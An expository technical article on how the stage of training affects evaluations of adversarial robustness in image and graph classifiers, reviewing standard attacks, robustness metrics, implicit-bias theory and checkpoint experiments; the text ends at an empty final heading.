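# How the training stage of a neural network affects the evaluation of its adversarial robustness

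## Adversarial attacks, robustness measures and stages of training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In images, the best-studied case, a change to the pixel values that a person would not notice can turn a classifier's correct answer into a confident mistake, and the same altered image often fools other classifiers. Researchers have studied the effect in neural networks since about 2013, partly because attackers could exploit it and partly because it gives a worst-case test of what a network has learned. Much of this research compares networks by the share of attacked images they classify correctly, which might be 55% with one defence and 50% with another. Each figure applies to a network at the point when its training ended, and the same network saved earlier or later might have scored differently.

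A classifier network takes an image as a list of numbers and computes a score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the network predicts the class with the highest probability. These outputs depend on the network's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

### Perturbation budgets and norms

Write $C(x)$ for the class that a network predicts for the input $x$. An altered input $x'$ is an adversarial example for $x$ if

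$$\|x' - x\| \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad C(x') \neq C(x).$$

The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest change an attack may make, and the double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of that change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) uses a slightly different condition, that the network must misclassify $x'$, and adds that papers differ on whether the network must also have classified $x$ correctly. These definitions are nearly equivalent for an accurate network, but they can give very different results for a half-trained one, which misclassifies many inputs even without an attack.

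Most of the literature measures perturbations in one of two norms. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single number in the input, so an $\ell_\infty$ budget lets every pixel change a little. The $\ell_2$ norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the summed squared changes, and it allows a large change in a few places if the rest of the input stays the same. Budgets in the two norms are not interchangeable. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget is 8/255, or eight steps on a 255-step brightness scale. Each image has 3,072 values (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), and a perturbation that changes every value by the full 8/255 has an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.74. A common $\ell_2$ budget on the same images is 0.5.

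Real attackers don't have to limit their changes by either norm, and Carlini and colleagues call this kind of budget highly limited as a model of real threats. They still defend using it because a network that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones.

### How the standard attacks work

An attack is a search for an $x'$ that meets the definition. Most attacks guide this search with a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is. The loss is usually cross-entropy, $L = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct class $y$. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the network under test and can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows how a small change in each pixel affects the loss.

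Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived the cheapest such attack from an observation about linear models. Take a weighted sum of $n$ inputs whose weights have average size $m$. If every input moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by $\epsilon m n$, so across thousands of pixels many invisible changes add up to a large one. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) treats the network as linear near $x$ and takes a single step:

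$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, this one step with a budget of 0.25 (pixel values run from 0 to 1) made a network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images.

A single-step attack such as FGSM is fast, but a network can resist it without being robust. The gradient at $x$ describes the loss only in the immediate neighbourhood of $x$, and a network can develop local gradients that do not lead the attack to adversarial examples, even though such examples remain close by. This effect, called gradient masking, makes the network look robust. *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* (Carlini, 2018) therefore advised against ever using FGSM as the only test.

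Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step many times with a smaller step size $\alpha$:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

After each step, the projection $\Pi$ moves the image back inside the budget. The search usually begins at a random point within the budget, and careful evaluators restart it several times. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. Evaluations still use both FGSM and PGD as test attacks, for instance in *Evasion Attacks* (2026), a deliberately small comparison accessible to students.

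Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turned the problem round. Their attack has no fixed budget and looks for the smallest change that works. For a chosen wrong class $t$, the $\ell_2$ version minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x+\delta)_i - Z(x+\delta)_t,\; 0\Big),$$

where $\delta$ is the change and $Z$ gives the logits. The second term reaches zero once class $t$ has the top score, and from then on only the size of the change matters. A binary search finds a suitable constant $c$. Since an attack without a budget should always succeed in the end, its success rate carries little information. Carlini recommended reporting the mean or median distance instead, or else imposing a stated cut-off beyond which an example counts as a failure.

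All of these attacks have settings, and a defender who chooses them badly will overstate the model's robustness. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces AutoAttack, which is meant to remove this choice. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts the model as failing on an image if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that shorten their steps when progress stalls, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that does not change when all the logits are scaled by the same factor. The third looks for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for 48 of 49 published models, and the difference exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them.

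One of those models shows why the second loss is needed. It classified 81.3% of unmodified CIFAR-10 images correctly, and its accuracy fell only to 79.7% under the cross-entropy version of PGD but to 40.2% under the full ensemble. The model's logits were so large that $p_y$ was almost exactly 1, which made the computed gradient vanish. Dividing all the logits by a constant, which changes no prediction, was enough to make ordinary PGD work again.

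AutoAttack is a strong test of classification, but other attacks can be harder to detect. In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) tested AutoAttack against a detector, which tries to flag adversarial inputs instead of classifying them correctly. On CIFAR-10, one simple detector that uses the image's frequency pattern missed none of AutoAttack's images at the usual perturbation budget, but missed about 43% of those from the Carlini-Wagner attack.

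In a transfer attack, an attacker without access to the network makes adversarial examples on a surrogate model, a different network trained for the same task, and hopes that they also fool the target. Transfer attacks are normally weaker than white-box attacks. Mądry and colleagues' defended CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attack and 64% against black-box and transfer attacks. When a transfer attack lowers accuracy more than a white-box attack does, Carlini treats it as a warning that gradient masking has made the white-box result unreliable.

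### What the robustness figures count

Suppose a network classifies 80 of 100 test images correctly. Under a given attack and budget, it still classifies 50 of those 80 correctly. The attack can also change the predicted class of 12 of the 20 images that the network already misclassified. The standard measures then have the following values.

| Measure | What it counts | Value here |
|---|---|---|
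| Clean accuracy | unmodified inputs classified correctly | 80% |
| Robust accuracy | all inputs still classified correctly under the attack | 50% |
| Drop in accuracy | clean accuracy minus robust accuracy | 30 points |
| Attack success rate | initially correct inputs that the attack turns into errors | 37.5% |
| Adversarial vulnerability | all inputs whose predicted class the attack changes | 42% |

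The last row follows *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019), which defines vulnerability as the probability that some change within the budget alters the predicted class, whether or not that class was correct. A switch from one wrong class to another therefore counts towards vulnerability but doesn't change accuracy. The drop in accuracy can never exceed vulnerability, and the two are equal when the network makes no errors before the attack. The gap between them thus tends to be widest early in training, when the network is still weak, which is one way that comparisons across training can mislead.

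Papers also use different denominators for the success rate. Lorenz and colleagues divide the number of successful attacks by all samples, so the 30 newly wrong images in the example would give a success rate of 30% instead of 37.5%. The choice of inputs also affects average minimum distances. Carlini and Wagner point out that if a network is only 80% accurate, an attack free to choose the easiest wrong class needs no change to the 20% of inputs that the network already misclassifies. These inputs count as zeros in an average over all inputs, which therefore mixes ordinary mistakes with susceptibility to attack.

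A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but a failed attack does not rule one out, because the search may have been poor. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

### A training run and its stages

Training starts from random weights. The training algorithm takes a small batch of labelled examples, computes the average loss, and moves the weights a short way in the direction that lowers it. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. The learning rate sets the length of each move, and most schedules reduce it as training goes on (learning-rate decay), often in abrupt cuts that bring a sudden fall in error. Researchers hold some labelled examples out of the weight updates. They use the validation set to choose settings and a stopping point, and the test set for the final figures. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved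 during training. Early stopping means ending the run, or picking a checkpoint, based on performance on held-out data.

Carlini and Wagner's own CIFAR-10 network is a fair example from the period. It trained for 50 epochs, with a learning rate that started at 0.01 and halved every ten epochs. It finished with 98% accuracy and a cross-entropy of 0.05 on the training images, against 80% and 1.2 on the validation images. They say it overfits significantly, which is true in one common sense, since it fits its training data far better than new data. But the final gap does not show whether an earlier checkpoint would have done better on the validation images, which is what matters for choosing when to stop training.

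Here, a model is underfitted if its training stopped while more training would still have improved accuracy on unseen data, and overfitted if training continued past the point of best performance on unseen data. A fitted model is at or near that point. Where that point falls depends on how performance is measured, and the two obvious measures can reach their best values many epochs apart.

A network can classify a few more unseen images correctly while its average loss on them rises, because it becomes more confident in its remaining mistakes. Classification error depends only on which class receives the highest probability, whereas cross-entropy also depends on the network's confidence. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) explains that cross-entropy can stay above zero after the error on the training set has reached zero. Further training then lowers it by raising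 confidence, including confidence in wrong answers on unseen images. In Carlini and Wagner's network, if the correctly classified 80% of validation images contributed almost nothing to the average loss of 1.2, the other 20% must have had an average loss of about 6, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.25% for the correct class.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) describes a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100 whose test error and test cross-entropy both dropped immediately when the learning rate was cut at epoch 250. Cross-entropy then worsened for the rest of training, while test error continued to fall from 29% to 27%. A checkpoint from the middle of this period is therefore underfitted as measured by test error but overfitted as measured by cross-entropy. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) quotes the study's conclusion that such large networks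 do overfit, but in their probabilities rather than their classification error.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found, on enlarged CIFAR-10 images, that test cross-entropy began to rise at around epoch 40 or 50 while test error kept falling until the end of training. When they attacked the networks, they found that training past the lowest cross-entropy tended to improve accuracy somewhat but made the networks considerably more vulnerable. A network's measured robustness therefore depended on whether cross-entropy or error was used to decide when to stop training.

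### Adversarial training

Some networks meet attacks during training itself. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim of adversarial training as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation is an attack that searches for the permitted input change with the highest loss on the current network. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to lower the loss on those altered inputs, averaged over the data. In practice, a few steps of PGD approximate the inner maximum, and the attack has to be rerun as the weights change.

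In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on an equally weighted mixture of clean and FGSM losses, which cut its error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. They chose the number of epochs using the error on attacked validation images, which was still changing after the error on clean validation images had levelled off. The choice of when to stop matters even more in later work on adversarial training, where robust accuracy can fall on test data while it still rises on training data (robust overfitting).

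This makes published rankings harder to interpret. In Croce and Hein's evaluation at the usual CIFAR-10 budget, the five most robust models had robust accuracies of 59.5%, 56.0%, 54.9%, 53.4% and 52.8%, so neighbours differ by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points. The models differ in training method and sometimes in training data, and their runs may not have ended at comparable stages. Measuring how much of a difference between two papers' results could come from the stopping point alone requires experiments that attack successive checkpoints of the same run and hold the rest of the set-up fixed.

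## What theory predicts about vulnerability during training

Most of the relevant theorems describe a network either before its first update or in the limit it approaches after very many updates. They cover less of the period in between, when people stop training. A useful starting point is to estimate how much a small change to the input can raise the loss.

### How much a small attack raises the loss

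Simon-Gabriel and colleagues begin with a first-order Taylor expansion. Close to an input $x$ the loss is roughly linear, so a change $\delta$ alters it by about $\nabla_x L \cdot \delta$. The most damaging change within the budget $\epsilon$ then raises the loss by about

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \nabla_x L \cdot \delta = \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_*.$$

The starred norm is the dual norm, the largest value the product can take when $\delta$ has size one. For an $\ell_2$ budget, the dual norm is also $\ell_2$, and the best attack points along the gradient. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, it is the $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute values, because the attacker can move every coordinate by the full $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss, which is the FGSM step.

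For a network with three inputs, a loss gradient of $(0.5, -0.2, 0.1)$ and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1, the change that raises the loss most is $(0.1, -0.1, 0.1)$. It raises the loss by $0.05 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.08$, which is 0.1 times the gradient's $\ell_1$ norm of 0.8. Changes of the same size with random signs would not affect the loss on average. The gap between adversarial and random noise widens with the number of inputs. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image had gradients of equal size, adversarial noise would change the loss about 55 times as much as typical random noise.

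The formula is exact only for infinitesimal changes. To test it on finite ones, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with several kinds and strengths of regularisation. The average gradient norm almost determined a network's vulnerability, regardless of the training method. But they limited perturbations to 0.5% of the pixel range, about a sixth of the usual 8/255, so the evidence for the linear approximation is strongest for small perturbations.

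A higher loss is also not yet a changed prediction. If $f_c$ is the logit of the correct class and $f_k$ that of a rival, the attacker has to close the gap $f_c - f_k$, and to first order this takes a change of size

$$\frac{f_c - f_k}{\|\nabla_x f_c - \nabla_x f_k\|_*}.$$

Multiplying all the logits by ten changes the loss and its gradient but not this distance, because the distance's numerator and denominator are both multiplied by ten. The loss gradient is a weighted sum, $\sum_k q_k(\nabla_x f_k - \nabla_x f_c)$, where $q_k$ is the probability the network gives to class $k$. It shrinks when the network becomes confident in the right answer and grows when the logits become more sensitive to the input. Training usually increases both confidence and sensitivity, so the first-order formula alone isn't enough to predict whether vulnerability rises or falls from one epoch to the next.

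### Vulnerability before training begins

Gradients are easier to predict at initialisation. Consider a single output connected directly to $d$ inputs. Standard initialisation gives each weight a variance of about $1/d$, which keeps the signal's size steady from layer to layer, so a typical weight has size $1/\sqrt{d}$. An $\ell_\infty$ attack can change every input by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction increases the output, so the output moves by about $\epsilon \cdot d \cdot 1/\sqrt{d} = \epsilon\sqrt{d}$. Goodfellow and colleagues estimated growth in proportion to $d$ because they held the average weight size fixed, but in practice it shrinks as the number of inputs grows.

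Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove the same $\sqrt{d}$ growth for deep networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on a positive input and output zero otherwise. The gradient of a logit with respect to one pixel is a sum over the active paths between them, and each path contributes the product of its weights. A fully connected network with hidden layers of widths $n_1, \dots, n_h$ has $n_1 \cdots n_h$ paths from each pixel to each logit, counting inactive ones. The squared product along each path averages $1/(d\,n_1 \cdots n_h)$ when inactive paths count as zero. The widths therefore cancel, leaving an average squared gradient of $1/d$ that does not depend on the network's depth or layer widths.

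The proof assumes that:

- each ReLU is inactive half the time, independently of the weights;
- the weights have mean zero and a variance of two divided by the number of inputs to their unit;
- weights in different layers are independent, and weights into the same unit are uncorrelated;
- every pixel has equivalent connections to the output.

Ordinary initialisation satisfies the conditions on the weights by design, and convolutional networks satisfy the last condition except for effects at the image border. The theorem does not cover residual networks, which add shortcuts around layers. Average pooling weakens the growth.

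Training breaks all of these independence assumptions, so only experiments can show what happens afterwards. The same study enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, which multiplies the input dimension $d$ by 64 and should multiply the $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient by eight. In trained networks, the norm still grew in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$, while accuracy stayed the same. Strong enough adversarial training flattened this growth.

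An untrained network is therefore a poor choice of robust baseline. Under the theorem's assumptions, the $\ell_2$ norm of a logit's gradient is about one regardless of input dimension, and for inputs scaled to unit variance the logits are also of order one. A perturbation of length about one can then reorder the classes, while a CIFAR-10 image on that scale has a length of about 55. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) reviews proofs from 2020 and 2021 that reach a similar conclusion by other methods. They show that in many ReLU networks with random weights, small $\ell_2$ perturbations of any fixed input are enough to change the output.

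The drop in accuracy under attack can understate how vulnerable an untrained network is. With ten equally common classes, such a network is right about 10% of the time, so an attack can lower its accuracy by at most about ten points, even if it changes nearly every prediction.

### Why the logits keep growing

Late in training, cross-entropy keeps pushing the logits apart even after the network classifies every training example correctly. The two-class linear case shows why. Let the score be $w \cdot x$, the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and the loss be $\log(1 + e^{-y\,w\cdot x})$. If $w$ already separates the two classes, doubling it leaves every prediction unchanged but lowers the loss on every example. When $y\,w\cdot x = 2$, for instance, the loss falls from 0.127 to 0.018. No finite $w$ therefore minimizes the loss, and gradient descent increases the norm of $w$ without limit.

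Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out how this happens. After $t$ steps,

$$w(t) = \hat{w}\log t + \rho(t),$$

where $\hat{w}$ is the shortest vector with $y_n\,\hat{w}\cdot x_n \ge 1$ for every training example, and the remainder $\rho$ stays bounded for almost all datasets. The direction of $\hat{w}$ is the maximum-margin separator, the one whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training points. Gradient descent ends up there because each example pulls on $w$ with a force that falls exponentially with its score. As the scores grow, only the examples nearest the boundary still have any influence.

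The training loss falls like $1/t$, but the distance from the limiting direction falls much more slowly, like $1/\log t$, so halving that distance requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. Soudry and colleagues prove the corresponding result for multiclass classification with softmax and cross-entropy. They also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs, far longer than usual, without regularisation or learning-rate decay.

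| Epoch | Norm of last weight layer | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 100 | 16.5 | 0.03 | 1.2% | 0.55 | 10.4% |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.02 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.54 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

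The norm grows by 6.7 between epochs 50 and 400 and by 7.2 between epochs 400 and 4,000, which is close to logarithmic growth. The theory also predicts how fast validation loss rises while validation error falls. If the limiting classifier misclassifies even one validation example, the loss on that example grows like $\log t$. Soudry and colleagues therefore advise against using validation cross-entropy to decide when to stop training if the aim is accuracy.

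*Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extended the result to linear networks of any depth and showed that it fails for losses that level off too slowly. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression at the Edge of Stability* (2023) covers large constant step sizes, again at a rate of $1/\log t$. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training in the same way, as mostly increasing the norm of the weights while slowly rotating their direction. However, the result depends on the optimiser. In an experiment by Soudry and colleagues, Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, did not reach the maximum-margin separator after two million epochs. A fixed penalty on the size of the weights also changes the result, because the optimal $w$ is then finite.

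For a linear classifier without a constant term, lengthening $w$ does not move the decision boundary, so it makes no input easier to attack. But it changes every measure that uses the loss, and very large logits can degrade the gradients an attack relies on. Whether the classifier becomes more or less robust depends on how $w$ rotates.

### Large margins and robustness to input changes

For a linear classifier under $\ell_2$ attacks, the distance from a correctly classified point to the boundary is $y\,w\cdot x/\|w\|_2$. The maximum-margin direction maximizes the smallest such distance in the training set. Because $w$ rotates toward this direction, longer training should eventually make the classifier more robust by this measure, at least on its training data.

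This does not carry over to $\ell_\infty$ attacks, where the distance to the decision boundary is $y\,w\cdot x/\|w\|_1$. Suppose the data consist of one point and its mirror image, with one strong feature of size 1 and a hundred weak features of size 0.1. The $\ell_2$ maximum-margin classifier weights each feature in proportion to its size, so an attacker needs to change each feature by only $2/11 \approx 0.18$. A classifier that ignored the weak features would withstand changes of up to 1, although its $\ell_2$ distance would be shorter (1 instead of 1.41). Gradient descent tends toward the $\ell_2$ solution even when the evaluation uses $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

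In a nonlinear network the link is weaker still. The counterpart of the maximum-margin problem is to find the smallest weights $\theta$ that still give every training example a score of at least one on the correct side:

$$\min_\theta \tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i N_\theta(x_i) \ge 1 \text{ for all } i.$$

Consider the problem of finding the smallest weights that classify every training example with an output margin of at least 1. Lyu and Li, and Ji and Telgarsky, showed that for a class of networks that includes two-layer ReLU networks, once the training loss is low enough, gradient descent with tiny steps moves the weights toward a direction that satisfies the first-order conditions of this problem. But small weights don't guarantee that the inputs are far from the decision boundary.

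Vardi and colleagues give an example with $d$ training points at right angles to each other, each of length $\sqrt{d}$, half of them in each class. One network has a separate unit for each point, with a negative bias that keeps it off for all the other points. Changing this network's classification of a training point takes a perturbation of at least $\sqrt{d}/2$. A second network gives the same outputs on the training points with weights half as large and no biases, so gradient descent should tend towards it instead. In this network, each point lies at the threshold of every other point's unit. Moving it slightly towards all the points of the opposite class switches on half of the units at once, and a perturbation of length $2\sqrt{2}$ changes the classification. For $d = 3{,}072$, the two distances are about 27.7 and 2.8.

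The general theorem applies to two-layer ReLU networks trained on points of length $\sqrt{d}$ with small inner products between them. Each class must make up a fair share of the points, and the number of points can be at most roughly $d$ divided by the largest inner product. Under these conditions a robust network exists, but training converges to one in which a single short vector flips the prediction on every training point when added to or subtracted from it. Randomly drawn points satisfy the conditions only if there are at most about $\sqrt{d}$ of them. In experiments with as many as $d^{1.5}$ random points, the same kind of perturbation still flipped the predictions on nearly all of them.

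That theorem applies only to training points, and its limit on their number excludes most real datasets. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, removed both restrictions for data that form Gaussian clusters with nearly orthogonal centres. The training set can be any size, but the number of clusters must be small compared with the dimension $d$. If the centres are random and the clusters are wide, the number of clusters can be about $\sqrt{d}$. Networks trained on such data classify new points well but can be fooled by perturbations much smaller than the distance between clusters.

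In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, Min and Vidal (2024) suggest that gradient descent does not by itself cause this vulnerability. They consider the same sort of data, with $K$ clusters whose centres have length one. Units with ordinary ReLUs tend to line up with the average direction of a whole class, and the resulting classifier fails at a perturbation of about $1/\sqrt{K}$, or 0.1 for a hundred clusters. Raising the ReLU's output to a power, with suitable scaling, encourages units to line up with individual clusters instead, which increases the critical perturbation size to about 0.71. Min and Vidal prove these robustness figures for two classifiers written down by hand. They conjecture that training arrives at these classifiers, and support this with a partial analysis and experiments.

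These results all describe the limit of training, which takes a long time to approach. To get near it, Vardi and colleagues kept raising the learning rate until the loss was below $10^{-30}$, whereas the CIFAR-10 network in the table still had a loss of $3 \times 10^{-5}$ after 4,000 epochs. A network that is non-robust in the limit could become more vulnerable throughout training, become less vulnerable from an even worse start, or alternate between the two.

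### A bound that grows with the number of epochs

Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025), in *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, put the number of epochs into the formula directly. They study graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph by combining each node's features with those of its neighbours. An attacker can alter the features or add and delete edges. They also give a version for ordinary networks, which bounds the average worst-case change in the output by

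$$\gamma = \epsilon \prod_{i} \left(2^t\,\|W_0^{(i)}\| + 2^{t+1}\,\|W_*^{(i)}\|\right).$$

Here $t$ is the number of epochs, $W_0^{(i)}$ is the initial weights of layer $i$, and $W_*^{(i)}$ is the local optimum to which training converges. The bound for feature attacks on a graph has one more factor, which depends on the graph's connections. In the bound for edge attacks, the product appears twice, so the initial weights matter more.

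The derivation has two steps. A layer can stretch a difference between two inputs by at most the norm of its weights, so the whole network can stretch it by at most the product of those norms. The second step limits how fast the norms can grow. If $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\beta$ limits how quickly the gradient of the loss can change, one update gives

$$\|W_{t+1}\| \le (1 + \eta\beta)\,\|W_t\| + \eta\beta\,\|W_*\|.$$

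With $\eta \le 1/\beta$ the first factor is at most two, so repeating the step $t$ times gives a factor of at most $2^t$. Vulnerability can fall while its upper bound rises, so this result doesn't prove Ennadir and colleagues' claim that more epochs bring more vulnerability.

This bound is also very loose. For two layers and 300 epochs, as in the study's experiments, it contains a factor of $2^{600}$, about $4 \times 10^{180}$. Ennadir and colleagues note that $(1+\eta\beta)^t$ can replace $2^t$ and is roughly linear in $t$ for a small learning rate. However, the linear approximation is accurate only when $t\eta\beta$ is small. If $\eta\beta$ is 0.01, the factor after 300 epochs is about 20, while the linear approximation gives 4.

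The bound grows because the inequality assumes that every update points in the worst possible direction. If the weights converge to a finite $W_*$, their norms must level off. The study's second bound assumes a strongly convex loss, which curves upwards in every direction like a bowl. In this bound, the term with the initial weights shrinks during training and the rest stays constant. Two valid bounds on the same quantity can evidently move in opposite directions. The second bound describes real training no better than the first, though, because neural networks don't generally have strongly convex losses. With cross-entropy on separable data, there may be no finite $W_*$, in which case the norms keep growing. In the table above, the norm of the last layer took 3,950 epochs to double. Even this growth need not change any predictions, because $\gamma$ limits how far the outputs move, not the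 number of errors.

The experiments are stronger evidence. Drawing the starting weights from a wider Gaussian made the networks more vulnerable, by 5 to 15 percentage points at the larger attack budgets. For an ordinary network on MNIST, the best and worst initialisation schemes gave similar clean accuracy, but their accuracy under attack differed by around 60 points at a budget of 0.1. The PGD attack in that test took steps of 0.1, as large as the budget, so some of the gap may reflect how well such a coarse search worked on each network. In the linear theory, the starting point has no effect on the final direction, but convergence is so slow that the starting point could easily still matter after a few hundred epochs.

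Ennadir and colleagues tested the effect of training time by measuring clean and attacked accuracy after every epoch on two citation networks, in which nodes are papers and edges are citations. Cora has 2,708 nodes in seven classes, and CiteSeer has 3,327 in six. They used a two-layer graph network with 16 hidden features and repeated each experiment ten times. Clean accuracy rose to a plateau, while attacked accuracy rose to a peak and then declined. They recommend stopping training at that peak.

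The bound isn't needed to explain the early rise in accuracy under attack, because a network that has not yet learned the task gets few answers right even without an attack. The later decline is more informative. Clean accuracy was holding steady, so the attack must have been overturning more correct answers. But the plots track accuracy, not the weights, so they cannot show whether the decline came from larger weight norms, a change in the weights' direction or a better-aimed attack.

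## Attacks on successive checkpoints of ordinary training

To find out when a network becomes vulnerable, experimenters save a checkpoint after every epoch and generate new adversarial examples against each one, using the same images and perturbation budget. Reusing one checkpoint's adversarial examples on another would measure transfer instead. Ennadir and colleagues attacked their graph networks in this way but plotted only accuracy. For image classifiers trained without adversarial examples, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tracked the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, studied similarly trained classifiers and estimated how far images lie from the decision boundary, the set of inputs where the network's two top classes tie.

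### Estimating the distance to the boundary

Nobody can compute this distance exactly for a deep network of realistic size, so Mickisch and colleagues approximated it with DeepFool, an attack that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced in 2016. DeepFool makes a first-order estimate of the distance to a tie between the predicted class and a rival class by dividing the gap between their scores by the length of the difference between their gradients. If the gap is 2 and the gradient difference has length 4, for example, the step has length 0.5. DeepFool finds the rival with the shortest step, takes that step, recomputes the gradients at the new point and repeats until the prediction changes. The estimated distance is the length of the sum of all the steps. A variant does the same for the $\ell_\infty$ norm. When DeepFool failed on an image, Mickisch and colleagues added Gaussian noise and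 tried again until they found an adversarial example, so every image contributed a distance to the average.

The search starts from the predicted class, whether or not it is correct, so a misclassified image has a positive distance. The same image would count as zero in the kind of average that Carlini and Wagner warned about. The average distance is therefore more closely related to adversarial vulnerability than to robust accuracy.

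DeepFool gives an upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary, since the boundary may be closer in a direction it did not try. The measured distance could therefore fall because the search improved, even if the boundary stayed where it was. Late in training, however, the search is more likely to get worse and overstate the distance. Mickisch and colleagues describe the functions that DeepFool linearises as class probabilities, and the gradient of a probability almost vanishes when the network is very confident. Dividing by a tiny gradient produces too long a step, which would make the late distances look too large. The researchers recommend checking the estimates with other strong attacks and with formal verification, which can supply lower bounds.

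### A peak after one epoch

Their main graphs show a convolutional network over 40 epochs of training on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. Each point is an average over 1,000 randomly chosen images.

Before the first update, the images lay very close to the decision boundary. After one epoch, the average distance jumped to its highest value of the whole run. It then fell steeply for a few epochs and more slowly afterward, and it kept falling even when accuracy was barely changing. The $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ distances followed the same pattern.

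The formula for DeepFool's step suggests why the curve has this shape. An untrained network gives all the classes similar scores. The first epoch widens the gap between the scores faster than it increases their sensitivity to the input, so the distance grows. If sensitivity later grows faster than the gap, the distance shrinks again even though the network is becoming more confident. This is only an inference from the formula, because Mickisch and colleagues did not plot the gap and the sensitivity separately.

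They conclude that training brings the boundary close and that initialisation does not predetermine this. Their curve only partly supports that conclusion, because the untrained network was also very easy to push across its boundary, as the theory of random networks would predict. Training improved robustness in the first epoch, and the later decline partly undid that improvement.

A fully connected network on MNIST showed a small but visible decline after the first epoch, although its test error was close to zero almost immediately. Mickisch and colleagues say that CIFAR-10 gave similar results, but they left those graphs and the details of the architectures to a later version of the paper. The error bars on their curves show variation between images, not how much the height or timing of the peak would vary between training runs with different random initial weights.

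### Why the distance keeps falling

Mickisch and colleagues reject overfitting as the explanation for the shrinking distance to the decision boundary, because the distance also fell in periods when test error was falling. They also reject a lack of capacity, because the same architectures kept a much larger distance when trained on adversarial examples. The capacity argument is fairly strong, at least for data this simple. The overfitting argument holds only if overfitting is measured by classification error, and they did not plot test cross-entropy, which can rise while error falls.

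They offer their own partial explanation. Misclassified images lay much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, and the network had also misclassified most of them in the previous epoch. Cross-entropy penalises these mistakes heavily, so the weight updates move the boundary towards the misclassified images until some are on the correct side. These newly correct images are still very close to the boundary.

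Attacking only the images a network classifies correctly can make it seem less robust after more training, even if the images it already got right are no easier to attack. Suppose a network classifies 80 of 100 images correctly and all 80 withstand the attack. After more training, it narrowly gets ten more right, and the attack succeeds on those ten but still fails on the first 80. The attack success rate has risen from 0% to 11%. Averaging the distance to the decision boundary over all 100 images avoids this problem, because the set of images stays the same. On Fashion-MNIST, this overall average fell too. The distribution for correctly classified images also shifted towards smaller distances by more than Mickisch and colleagues thought the newly correct images could explain.

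### Vulnerability rises with test cross-entropy

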